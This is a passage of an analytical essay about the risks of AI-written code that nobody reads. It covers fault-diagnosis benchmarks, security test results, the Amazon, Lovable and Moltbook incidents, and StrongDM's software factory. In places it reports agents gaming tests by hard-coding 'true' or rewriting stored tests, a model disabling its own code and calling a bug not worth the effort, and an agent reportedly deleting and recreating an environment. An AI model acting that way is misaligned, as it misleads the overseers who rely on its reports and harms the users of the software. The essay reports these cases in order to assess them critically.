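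In *The imminent risk of vibe coding* (2026), a developer who reviews changes to a shared code base writes that models asked for a fix add a patch and leave the messy code around it alone, which makes the next change harder to do by hand and so increases reliance on the model. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to fix a bug. When shown the error again, it disabled the code it had just written and replied that the problem wasn't worth the effort.

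*Some thoughts on LLM coding* reports that Anthropic spent a month on a regression that made its coding agent, Claude Code, use up customers' quotas five to ten times faster. The company had a working older version, knew when the fault began and had dozens of people offering logs, but apparently kept making changes without being sure any had worked. The case would be striking because the creator of Claude Code reportedly says that models write all of its code. But this is an outsider's account, and faults in hand-written software sometimes take a month to fix too.

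The same essay describes how its author had a model build half a dozen similar pages for a private app. Each page worked, but the model had structured each one slightly differently, and the author began to need the model for every change. When asked to merge the pages, the model failed to identify what they had in common. The author then merged them by hand in under an hour and ended up with a tenth of the code. At least in a small program, a competent person can recover the theory quickly once they decide to read the code.

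### How well agents find the cause

Researchers test this ability mostly on microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. A fault in one often shows up as errors in another, so finding the root cause means tracing the errors back. In these tests, the model usually gets recorded logs, measurements and traces of calls, and must identify the component at fault.

The best results are now good. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 90 cases from eight public datasets, letting them investigate in several ways. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6.1 Sol named the right component first in 87.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%, compared with 38.9% for the best statistical method and 5.5% for random guessing. The study left out the strongest models from Anthropic and Google because they cost too much.

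In one case, as with the double charge, the component at fault raised no errors of its own. A shop's inventory service had become unreachable, and the visible errors all came from the shopping cart. An agent running on the much weaker GPT-6 Luna counted the failed calls, found 1,291 log lines in which the cart couldn't connect to inventory, and confirmed that inventory's traffic had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. The agent named the right service after 31 database queries. Another agent on the same model, following a fixed procedure that didn't include checking the logs, wrongly named the cart.

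However, the agent needed some report of a problem to find the cause, and here the cart's log contained over a thousand such reports. Bi and colleagues left out cases if neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the data. That is sensible for a fair test, but it removed 56 of the 542 cases they screened, and these may be the ones most like Anna's. They also asked only for the name of a component. For the double charge, "the payment service" would count as correct, but the team would still not know about the clock.

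Scores are lower on ITBench-AA, a set of 59 incidents that *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes as written by people and based on real events. When Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced the test in May, 19 of the incidents were new and kept private, and Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. An agent that misses any of the causes gets nothing for that attempt, and one that finds them all loses points for every wrong component it adds, so a score of 56% doesn't mean that the agent misdiagnosed 44% of the incidents. Still, an engineer who gets two wrong causes along with the right one has more work to do, or may change two components that weren't at fault.

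An agent can also name the right cause by luck. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on two systems and checked whether they had gathered the evidence that would confirm their diagnosis. The best model's accuracy was 78% on one system and 68% on the other. GPT-5 named the right cause without confirming it in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases. *DataTrace* (2026) also found lucky guesses among agents that diagnose faults in data systems. Most tests give a lucky guess full marks, but it is a poor basis for a repair because the agent has located the fault without establishing how it works.

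*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines how diagnoses fail in 5,000 runs of models from early 2026. Failing agents drifted to unrelated services, repeated shallow searches, or didn't use decisive evidence that was available to them. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but never checked its measurements, then returned to the symptom and reported the service affected by the fault. Accuracy fell as the chain from cause to symptom grew longer. These failures resemble the start of a failed repair, though the models tested are no longer the best available.

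None of these results is strong evidence about unfamiliar faults. The faults in ITBench-AA include exhausted quotas, failed rollouts and broken network connections, which any experienced operator has seen many times. Several of the systems are demonstration shops that researchers have used for years.

A more direct test compares repairs of bugs from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) did this with 534 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Agents produced patches equivalent to the real fix at a rate up to 25% higher for the older bugs. The gap was smaller in other comparisons, and even at 25%, performance did not collapse on the newer bugs. The models may have seen some of the old fixes or known the older code better, or the newer bugs may simply be harder.

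*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers a weaker hint that models do better on familiar code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of 60 repair tasks in Python, a language that dominates much public code, and 15% of 60 tasks in Go. However, the Go tasks may have been harder, and one of the other models did about equally badly in both languages.

The evidence here gives some support to the claim that agents do worse on unfamiliar faults, but none to the stronger claim that they are helpless with them. The benchmarks with the newest models mostly don't test the stronger claim.

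### What has gone wrong in practice

The largest numbers come from New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026), for which Hanover Research surveyed 200 US managers and executives at organisations that use AI to write software. Of the respondents, 82% reported at least one production failure from AI-generated code in the past six months, 78% said incidents had increased over the past year, and 86% said senior staff spent more time fixing code.

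The 82% includes compliance and governance issues, which 30% of the organisations reported, so it is less dramatic than it looks. The survey has no comparable figure for human-written code, and an organisation that ships far more code will have more incidents even if the code is just as good. Managers may also not know which code caused which incident. In the survey, 94% of them rated AI-generated code as better than human code.

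Help Net Security credited New Relic's study with the near-double rate of critical runtime issues, but the figure isn't from the survey. The report gives it as 1.7 times and links it to a white paper by CodeRabbit.

New Relic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, points out that when models write most of the code, the engineer who answers the alarm has probably not written the part that failed. The survey doesn't show whether this makes repairs slower.

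The best-known incidents are Amazon's, and the company disputes most of what the press has reported about them. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also spoke of a second incident.

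Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning someone had the wrong access rights, and that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. The company said the event affected only a service that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the event. It called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". Even so, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. A senior AWS employee calls the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

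In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours, and more than 22,000 users reported trouble (Fortune, 2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Roytburg cites the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

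Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting a user error spread too far. That description understates the AI tool's role, though outdated wikis also misled engineers long before such tools existed.

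These outages are weak evidence for premise 2. If Amazon is right, no AI-written code failed in the March incidents. If the Financial Times is right about December, an agent chose a standard but drastic remedy without regard for what depended on the system, which looks like one step of the failed-repair sequence. But nobody has reported that Amazon's engineers couldn't work out what had happened. The more obvious lesson is about how much an agent should be able to do without permission.

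### Would people do better?

People also meet faults they have never seen, in code they have never read. An on-call engineer may look after dozens of services that other teams wrote. The experiments on comprehension suggest that such an engineer will be slow, and in Naur's example the groups at the customers' sites got stuck. But those groups could ask the producer's team, which still held the theory of the program. When no human has read the code, the engineer can only ask the agent. A fair test would therefore compare an agent working alone with an agent working alongside someone who understands the system, which the benchmarks of fault diagnosis don't do.

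Agents search logs much faster than any human can read them. In one run by Bi and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol searched the data with database queries and got 85.6% of the cases right, taking about 45 seconds per case. Getting a likely cause within a minute is useful even to an engineer who knows the system, and a wrong suggestion does little harm if somebody checks it before acting on it.

Models are also improving quickly, gaining nine points on ITBench-AA in half a year. Some failures can be fixed without a better model. Lu and colleagues built a simple safeguard against the failure patterns they had found, and it raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the setup.

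Bi and colleagues ran each case three times on GPT-6 Luna and three times on the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. About a third of the cases came out right in some runs and wrong in others on Luna, compared with only 7 or 8% on Sol. But the share of cases that an agent solved at least once rose by just 2 to 7 points. The stronger model mostly became more reliable on cases the weaker one could already solve in some runs, and it failed on roughly one case in ten every time. Asking again doesn't help with those cases, and a team that has nothing else to try is back in the failed-repair sequence. The size of this remainder is uncertain, because 90 cases is a small sample and some of the unsolved cases may have wrong labels or too little evidence.

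### When neither a model nor a person can trace the fault

In a thought experiment from the summer of 2026, people no longer read or write code, and models have moved to a programming language designed for them. Many conventions of good code, such as short functions and clear names, exist because human memory is limited, so the models could drop them. But the models may have limits of their own, and code that ignored those limits would become hard for them to change. They couldn't learn from human experience what to avoid. The problem might never arise, or the models might solve it in time. If they didn't, the code could contain a fault that neither models nor people were able to find.

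This is speculation, and one obvious obstacle is that models learn to program from large amounts of existing code, which a new language wouldn't have. Today's unread code is still readable. Most of it is in languages like Python, and a company can pay someone to read it when the agent gets stuck, as the man who wrote the half-dozen pages did for his own app. That option becomes less valuable as programs grow and fewer people practise reading them, and it would disappear if code were no longer meant for people to read.

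The risk will shrink as models improve only if their progress carries over to faults unlike those they have seen. Tasks that models can't have trained on would test this. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), for example, has 731 public repair tasks, 276 from the private code of start-ups, and 858 held back to check whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones. If scores rise much more on the public tasks than on the others, models are mainly getting better at familiar faults.

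Agents would also have to recognise when they haven't found the cause, and stop patching. A team can partly enforce this without reading the code by refusing any repair until the agent has reproduced the fault. Under that rule, the team would have refused the lock in the double-charge case, because the agent could never have made the service charge twice the way Anna experienced. Agents also need evidence of the cause. According to New Relic, 78% of teams often or always ask the model to build logging into the code it writes, but a record of clock corrections helps only if a person or a model has set one up.

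The last condition, and the one most open to doubt, is that software doesn't become harder to diagnose as fast as agents get better at diagnosing it. Teams tend to use better agents to build more, as the growth of code at Meta suggests. If nobody reads the new code either, a stronger agent may face harder faults in a larger system, with the same number of people available to help when the agent fails.

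## Requirements that nobody wrote down

The other claim in premise 2 is that requirements nobody stated go unfound. An agent can do a familiar task without any strange faults and still leave out something the owners would have insisted on if asked. The invoice download that let Anna read a stranger's invoice was one example. The code for a similar feature shows why such an omission is easy to miss.

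### A report by its number

Suppose the shop starts offering business customers a monthly spending report. Somebody asks the agent for an endpoint, an address at which the program answers requests, that returns a report by its number to users who have logged in. The agent writes this in Python:

```python
@app.get("/reports/{number}")
def get_report(number: int, user = Depends(logged_in_user)):
    report = reports.find(number)
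    if report is None:
        raise HTTPException(status_code=404)
    return report
```

The second line blocks anyone who hasn't logged in. The rest looks up the report by its number and returns it, or returns a "not found" error (code 404) if no report has that number.

The agent also writes three tests, which check that Anna can log in and get her report, that a visitor who hasn't logged in gets a refusal, and that a request for a report number that doesn't exist gets "not found". All three pass, and together they run every line. But Bert can log in, enter the number of Anna's report and read it. The only visible sign of the flaw is that the function receives `user` but never uses it.

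The repair is half a line:

```python
    if report is None or report.owner_id != user.id:
```

This test would have caught the flaw:

```python
def test_bert_cannot_fetch_annas_report():
    report = create_report(owner=anna)
    response = log_in_as(bert).get(f"/reports/{report.number}")
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

The code alone doesn't show whether the reports are private. If they were public price lists, the agent's first version would be correct and the extra check would be a bug.

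### Where requirements drop out

A requirement like this can be missing from the public code that models learn from, the training that follows, and the user's request. AI developers disclose little about their training data, so some of this account is inference.

Public code contains many ownership checks, but much less information about why they are there or where else one is needed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which examines faults in coding benchmarks, notes that people in open-source projects wrote issues and pull requests for each other, often over long exchanges. The description, the merged code and the tests don't always match, and the tests may check one change without defining a general standard.

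In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 features from open-source Python projects. Developers had first written each feature with a security flaw and later fixed it. The flawed versions passed the functional tests, which averaged 67 per feature. The security tests, an average of 3.5 per feature, came from the commits that fixed the flaws. The researchers picked features that fit this pattern, so the numbers don't describe public code in general, but they do show that real projects with large test suites often don't record a security requirement until somebody has broken it.

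Training can lose the requirement again. After learning from existing text, a model practises on coding tasks and receives rewards for good solutions. Suppose it writes the report endpoint twice, once with the ownership check and once without, and the reward depends only on the three tests above. Both versions earn the same reward, so this training doesn't favour the safe one.

Zhao and colleagues cite published research systems that learned with test results as the reward, so the practice is documented. In *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records*, Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, gives the same explanation for today's models in general. For commercial models, this explanation remains an inference from how they behave. A comparison of two Gemini models by Zhao and colleagues fits it. In one setup, Gemini 3 Pro got about twice as many features working as Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.1% against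 18.3%), but on the features that all the tested models got working, its solutions were secure less often (21.4% against 30.4%). The comparison rests on at most 37 features per setup, so it's only a hint.

Users' prompts very likely leave such requirements out, but there is little direct evidence of how often. Benchmark prompts omit them because researchers assume that real users do. That assumption is reasonable, since people rarely ask for a rule they don't know they need, but a count of how often real prompts include these requirements would be better evidence.

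### How often agents add what nobody asked for

A requirement missing at all three points can still end up in the code, because models, like good programmers, do many things nobody asked them to do. Several groups have tried to measure how often this happens by scoring whether the code works separately from whether it is secure.

*BaxBench* (2025) consists of 392 tasks, covering 28 kinds of server program in each of 14 frameworks across six programming languages. The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 and could exploit about half of the working programs the models wrote.

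Zhao and colleagues turned their 186 features into a harder test called SusVibes. They took the version of each project from just before the security fix, removed the feature, and had a model write a request describing only what the feature should do. An agent then had to add the feature back to the project, which averaged 236,000 lines. Of the 12 combinations of agent and model they tried, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 got the most features working, at 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. About four in five of its working solutions were insecure, even though the instructions included a general reminder to consider security.

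One of those solutions was a password check for Django, a popular web framework. For accounts without a usable password, the agent's code answered immediately, while the original does a dummy calculation so that every answer takes about the same time. An attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies. Very few people would think to include in a prompt the requirement that a program's speed must not reveal information.

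Zhao and colleagues overstate the risk when they warn that users who accept whatever passes the functional tests will introduce a vulnerability around 80% of the time. Their tasks consist entirely of features that a human programmer had already gotten wrong, and most programming tasks don't invite such mistakes.

Endor Labs has since run newer agents on a 200-task version of SusVibes. The figures below come from Endor Labs' leaderboard, its posts on Opus 4.7 and *Agent Security League*, and a vendor blog, Hyrax (2026), which relays the June results.

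| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | about 91% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |

The last column is calculated by division, and the 91% is derived from the 68-percentage-point gap that Endor Labs reports for Opus 4.7. That gap is wider than the earlier median of 45 points, although the company describes it as narrower. The agents have improved at both security and function since the start of 2026. Still, about seven in ten working solutions from the best of them contain the flaw that the human programmer also introduced.

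Veracode, which sells security testing, claims that there has been no such improvement. For its first test, in 2025, it took existing functions and replaced part of each with a comment describing what the finished code should do. ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* reports that 45% of the completed code contained known flaws. According to Veracode (2026), the average pass rate over four rounds and more than 100 models is 56%, almost the same as the year before. An average over so many models would change slowly even if the newest were much better, but the latest round doesn't look much better either. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), which covers 11 new models and 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 has the highest score, 68%, and six models score between 50% and 53%.

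Veracode contrasts these scores with nearly perfect syntax, but correct syntax only means that the code compiles. Unlike SusVibes, this comparison doesn't show whether code that works is also safe. Results also vary greatly by type of flaw. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in other visitors' browsers.

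Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training for programmers, built an index on a method it created with RMIT University. *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports that 16 models generated 1,760 complete codebases, with an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities in each, 4.3 of them severe. The most common vulnerability was writing sensitive information to log files. Most teams in New Relic's survey ask the model to build in logging, but they may not think to tell it to keep passwords out of the logs. Secure Code Warrior's *New research to help you take control of AI-driven development* reports that between about 32% and 65% of output was secure, depending on the model. An average of 15 vulnerabilities per codebase means little without the size of the codebases and a comparable figure for human programmers.

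A small test from April 2026 had much better results. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two agents to build the same web app, with logins, file uploads and admin controls. The prompts listed the features but left the security decisions open. After 12 sessions, the researchers ran 33 attacks on the finished code, including attempts to use admin functions without permission. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 met 84.7% of the most important security requirements, and Codex with GPT-5.4 met 83.3%, according to Amplifying, which published the study. The framework mattered far more than the agent. FastAPI apps scored 92 to 96%, and Next.js apps scored 73 to 75%.

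The results probably differ from those of SusVibes because Ong and Vikati tested for precautions that most web apps need, while Zhao and colleagues tested for mistakes that a professional had made. *AutoSUIT Bench* (2026), a test from outside the security industry that covers 232 types of flaw, supports this explanation. It found that models do well on the flaws at the top of the standard list and worse on those further down. So an agent will often meet an unstated requirement that nearly every program has, but will do so less reliably if the requirement is unusual or specific to one business.

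All these security results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Newer models may do better, given how much the SusVibes scores rose in the first half of the year.

### Requirements other than security

Open-source projects also expect a change to follow their conventions, stay readable and leave the rest of the program unaffected. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, examined how often code that passes its tests also meets these expectations. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a model.

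The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR expressed all merge rates as a percentage of that figure. On this scale, the models' merge rate was about 24 percentage points lower than their score on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests missed these failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. That improvement in quality would be a little surprising if developers rewarded models only for passing tests. Perhaps they also reward readable code, or quality improves along with general ability.

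METR doesn't conclude that agents can't meet these standards, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The reviewers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted, so some unwritten requirements may be one maintainer's taste.

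The issue persists in late-2026 models. Snorkel AI tracks how code quality degrades over 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra's bloat score was 0.70 at medium effort, the same as Claude Opus 5.5's, but 0.56 at a higher setting. The tidiness of the code therefore depends partly on how much computation the user pays for.

### Two exposed databases

Two incidents show what can happen when nobody states who may see which data. Both involve websites that fetch data directly from a database hosted by Supabase. Each page contains a key that anyone can find. The key is harmless as long as the database has row-level security, a set of rules that determines which rows each visitor may read or change. Without those rules, anyone with the key can request entire tables.

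Lovable's product builds websites from plain-language descriptions. On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer was looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) recounts altering one of the site's requests and receiving the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. When he reported this on X, Lovable denied the problem, then deleted its posts and took the site down for a while. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, but he published a detailed account of his findings.

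Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that opened the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried the same trick. It worked on 303 endpoints in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. Because the script checked only the homepages, the true share may have been higher.

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March, and the company confirmed receipt three days later. On 14 April, an engineer at Palantir independently found the flaw and showed publicly that he could extract people's debts and home addresses. Ten days later, Lovable released a security scanner, but it only checked whether a table had any access rule, so a rule that let everybody in would pass. In a technical note, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer describes the fault as rules that "don't match the business logic". A scanner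 would need a written statement of the business logic to check for that, and there wasn't one.

On 24 May, Palmer tried Linkable again. The site now restricted what logged-in users could see, but the restrictions no longer applied when he removed the login details from his request. He could also add a record marked as paid without paying. A Lovable employee maintained this site, and it was still vulnerable 64 days after Palmer's email. Palmer published the vulnerability on 29 May.

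Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. It argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2025-48757 Detail*). That may be right contractually. But people who use Lovable because they can't program are unlikely to know that they need to write access rules, and the company's own employee got them wrong too.

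Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar hole. Its founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. On 31 January 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the Supabase key within minutes. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database had no row-level security. Anyone could read 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys to people's OpenAI accounts. An attacker could use a token to take over an agent's account. Wiz also edited a live post.

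Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook's first fix, 83 minutes later, closed three tables. A second fix closed four more, but Wiz's researchers then found that they could still change posts. After the third fix, they found more tables, containing another 29,631 email addresses. The fourth fix closed the last tables at 01:00.

Moltbook contained the flaw less than three hours after the alarm was raised, which suggests that a team can sometimes repair unread code quickly. However, outside experts were telling Moltbook what was still open. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had discovered the same flaw independently, so it wasn't hard to find, and an attacker would not have reported it to the founder.

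### Stating the requirement

Telling the agent to write secure code can help, but not always by much. In BaxBench, a general security reminder helped the reasoning models, and in some scenarios nearly all programs became secure. SusVibes already included such a reminder, and stronger hints helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent first had to choose the likely flaws from a list, that share rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. The agent picked about seven types per task, when on average only one applied, and still often missed the right one.

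But naming a type of flaw is less useful than stating the requirement. The instruction "avoid broken access control" doesn't specify who may read a report. If the prompt said "users may fetch only their own reports", the agent would very probably write the check. These studies didn't test instructions that specific, so they may understate how well such instructions work when somebody knows what to ask for.

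Some requirements are general enough that nobody has to think of them each time. A company can put "check who owns a record before returning it" in the standing instructions for every agent. A framework or database can also refuse access by default, and Wiz recommends that AI tools switch on row-level security automatically. If the shop's database did this, Anna couldn't open even her own report until someone wrote a rule allowing it. The first functional test would fail, so the missing requirement would be hard to overlook. The agent might still pass the test by writing a rule that lets everybody in, and Lovable's scanner would have accepted that rule.

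Another reply is that people make the same mistakes. SusVibes can't show that agents are worse, because the human programmers' first versions would score zero on its security tests by design. The Veracode and Secure Code Warrior figures and the Lovable and Moltbook cases have no human baseline. METR's study has one but isn't about security. A fair comparison would give programmers and agents the same short requests, without telling either that security mattered, and then attack what they built. Until somebody does this on a reasonable scale, the evidence supports the claim that agents often leave out unstated requirements, but not that they do so more often than people do.

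The most serious objection to premise 2 is that reading the code may not help, because readers can't see that something is missing unless they already know it should be there. Someone who doesn't know that reports are private will find nothing wrong with the six lines above, and a shop manager who has never opened the file may know this better than a contractor who has read it all. In the Lovable and Moltbook cases, the missing rules belonged in the database, so someone could have read the code for every page without noticing their absence.

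## Testing in place of reading

People who reject premise 3, the claim that tests don't close the gap, also think reading was always a limited tool. In their view, people read code because it was the best way to find out how the program would behave. In Present of Coding's *No, I Don’t Read My Code*, a writer who builds software with Claude Code and can't say much about the JavaScript in it asks what people were trying to get by reading code and whether there are better ways to get it now.

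In *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, Kindel, who has led teams that built parts of Windows and Amazon's Alexa, argues that reading code became so important because, for fifty years, only the code couldn't be wrong about the program. Specifications, comments and demos were less reliable. He thinks this has changed because a team can now have agents build as many automated checks as it needs.

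Reviewers also can't keep up with the amount of code. Ankit Jain, in *How to Kill the Code Review*, cites data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that use AI heavily merge 98% more pull requests, and their review time is up 91%. Jain doesn't say whether that is the total time or the time per pull request. If it's the total, reviewers spend about as long on each change as before but have nearly twice as many to review. If it's per change, the total has nearly quadrupled. Jain runs Aviator, which sells tools to teams that work with agents, so he has a commercial interest in replacing code review.

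Kindel's best argument is that reviewing a check carefully once is a better use of attention than reviewing every change lightly. If the invoice shop spends an hour on a test in which Bert tries to open Anna's invoice, the test will check every later version of the page, whereas an hour spent reading one change covers only that change, and the next one may undo it.

Some large companies have long relied on other checks besides reading code. Engineered Intelligence's *Windows on Black Boxes* recounts how Kent Beck, who wrote the standard book on test-first programming, joined Facebook in 2011. He wrote tests for his first feature and still caused an incident on the site, because of connected code he hadn't found. Facebook had few such tests at the time and relied on later checks: employees used each feature before the public did, a phased release limited how many people a fault could reach,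 and engineers watched the results. Facebook also reviewed code, so the story is a better argument for adding checks to reading than for dropping it.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, an access-control company, has gone furthest. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy set up a team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan to see how far they could get without writing code by hand. McCarthy (2026) gives the two rules they arrived at in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

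At first the agents didn't get very far. When the team added tests, the agents began to take shortcuts. An agent that has to pass a narrow test can write a function that returns "true" whatever input it receives. If the test is stored with the code, the agent can also rewrite the test to match its code.

The team then replaced tests with scenarios. A scenario describes a complete user task, such as "Anna logs in, finds her March invoice, downloads it and forwards it to her accountant." The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agent can't see them and write code that works only for them. Researchers similarly hold out data to check whether a model has learnt something general or just memorised its examples. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares held-out scenarios to an external team of testers, which he calls expensive but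 highly effective.

Next, the team stopped scoring results as pass or fail. Much of its software contains language models, so the same request can produce different results each time. A model judges the runs, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the invoice shop ran 40 scenarios 25 times each, and the judge approved 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%.

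That score suits a chat assistant better than a permission check. The 30 failures could be clumsy answers scattered over many scenarios, or all be runs in which Bert opened Anna's invoice. McCarthy doesn't mention a separate limit for failures that must never happen, although a team could easily add one.

Running thousands of scenarios against real outside services would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. The team therefore had agents build working copies, or "digital twins", of six services that its software depends on: Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. According to Willison, the team gave the agents each service's full public documentation to work from. Taylor added that the team used popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to a service, as the standard for each twin to meet. The team could then run thousands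 of scenarios an hour and test failures that it couldn't safely cause in the real services.

The client libraries are a useful check because StrongDM's agents didn't write them. But a twin can only copy behaviour that shows up in the documentation or the libraries. If Okta does something undocumented in a rare case, the twin probably won't, and every scenario that depends on that behaviour will give the wrong result.

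People write the specification, then agents write the code, run it through the scenarios, and revise it until the results are good enough. In StrongDM's *Factory*, people only state what the software should do and correct the system as a whole.

### Results and aftermath

McCarthy published no defect counts, satisfaction scores or security findings. The main evidence that the method worked was a demo and some released software. Willison saw the demo in October 2025, when the three-person team was three months old and already had its twins and many simulated testers running. The software managed users' permissions across connected services, and Willison remarked that security software is the last thing one would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

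Willison says the most consequential question in software development is how to prove that software works if agents write both the program and its tests. Held-out scenarios answer part of this question, because they stop the coding agent from tailoring its work to the test. But they don't help with anything the scenarios leave out. StrongDM's company blog says humans define the scenarios the system must handle, but McCarthy's article shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, so models probably write at least some of them.

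Willison also questions the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the method is far less interesting at that price, since only a company with very profitable products could afford it.

Attractor, one of the two programs StrongDM released, is the coding agent at the centre of the factory, and it consists of a specification with no code. Users give the specification to their own agent, which builds the program. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Building Attractor* did this and got a working agent, but was amazed that the specification ran to 6,000 to 7,000 lines. StrongDM's *Products* says that Attractor runs from start to finish "when the work is fully specified". Most companies would find it hard to specify their work that fully.

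The other program, cxdb, stores the history of agents' conversations and has about 32,000 lines of code. Another commenter read a few of its files for a few minutes and found that it ignored errors it should probably have reported, searched the text of its own error messages to decide what to do next, and contained an 800-line block of code. The commenter wasn't certain that any of this was a bug. The instructions also referred to a software package that apparently didn't exist. A team member thanked the commenter, promised to set agents to work on the list, and said that human experts could still generally beat the models. The factory hadn't fixed problems that a person found in minutes, though a program can have all of these weaknesses and still satisfy its users. The Hacker News thread *Software factories and the agentic moment* also reports that StrongDM had merged cxdb's change history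 into one entry, so outsiders can't see how the agents built it.

Within a month, StrongDM was bought by Delinea, which sells tools for managing privileged access. The purchase was completed on 5 March 2026. Delinea's announcement, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026), doesn't mention the factory. Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea that requires a person to use a physical key to approve a software factory's high-risk steps, such as releasing new code. The key proves who approved the release, but not that they understood it. The product uses StrongDM ID, an identity service that StrongDM lists among the tools its AI team built. If the team followed its own rules, code that no human has read is now part of a commercial security product.

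The team's three founders have since started companies. Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026) reports that Taylor and Chauhan founded Software Dark Factories Inc to help others adopt the method. Commoncog's author had thought the idea too good to be true, but their demo in June left him feeling that software engineering as he knew it was dying. McCarthy now runs Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his speaker profile on the events site Sched. There still seems to be no public account of how StrongDM's unread code has performed for customers.

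### What other teams still look at

Kindel says he has built or upgraded five significant products in 120 days without seeing a line of code. He looks hardest at the specification, then at the automated checks, then at the running program, which he tries himself. He reads test plans with far more suspicion than he ever read code. He also has an agent build a rough version, lets people test it, deletes everything except the specification and the tests, and has an agent rebuild the product to a higher standard.

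He opens the code only as an exception, when a check fails strangely, when agents disagree, or when something seems expensive or insecure. This approach would not have caught the missing ownership check in the shop's spending reports. All the tests passed, and anyone who logged in and opened their own report would have seen what they expected. Such a flaw usually gives no warning until somebody tries to exploit it.

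Jain proposes five layers of checks, on the theory that each will miss something but they will rarely all miss the same thing:

1. Several agents attempt the same task, and the team keeps the version that passes the most checks or changes the least code.
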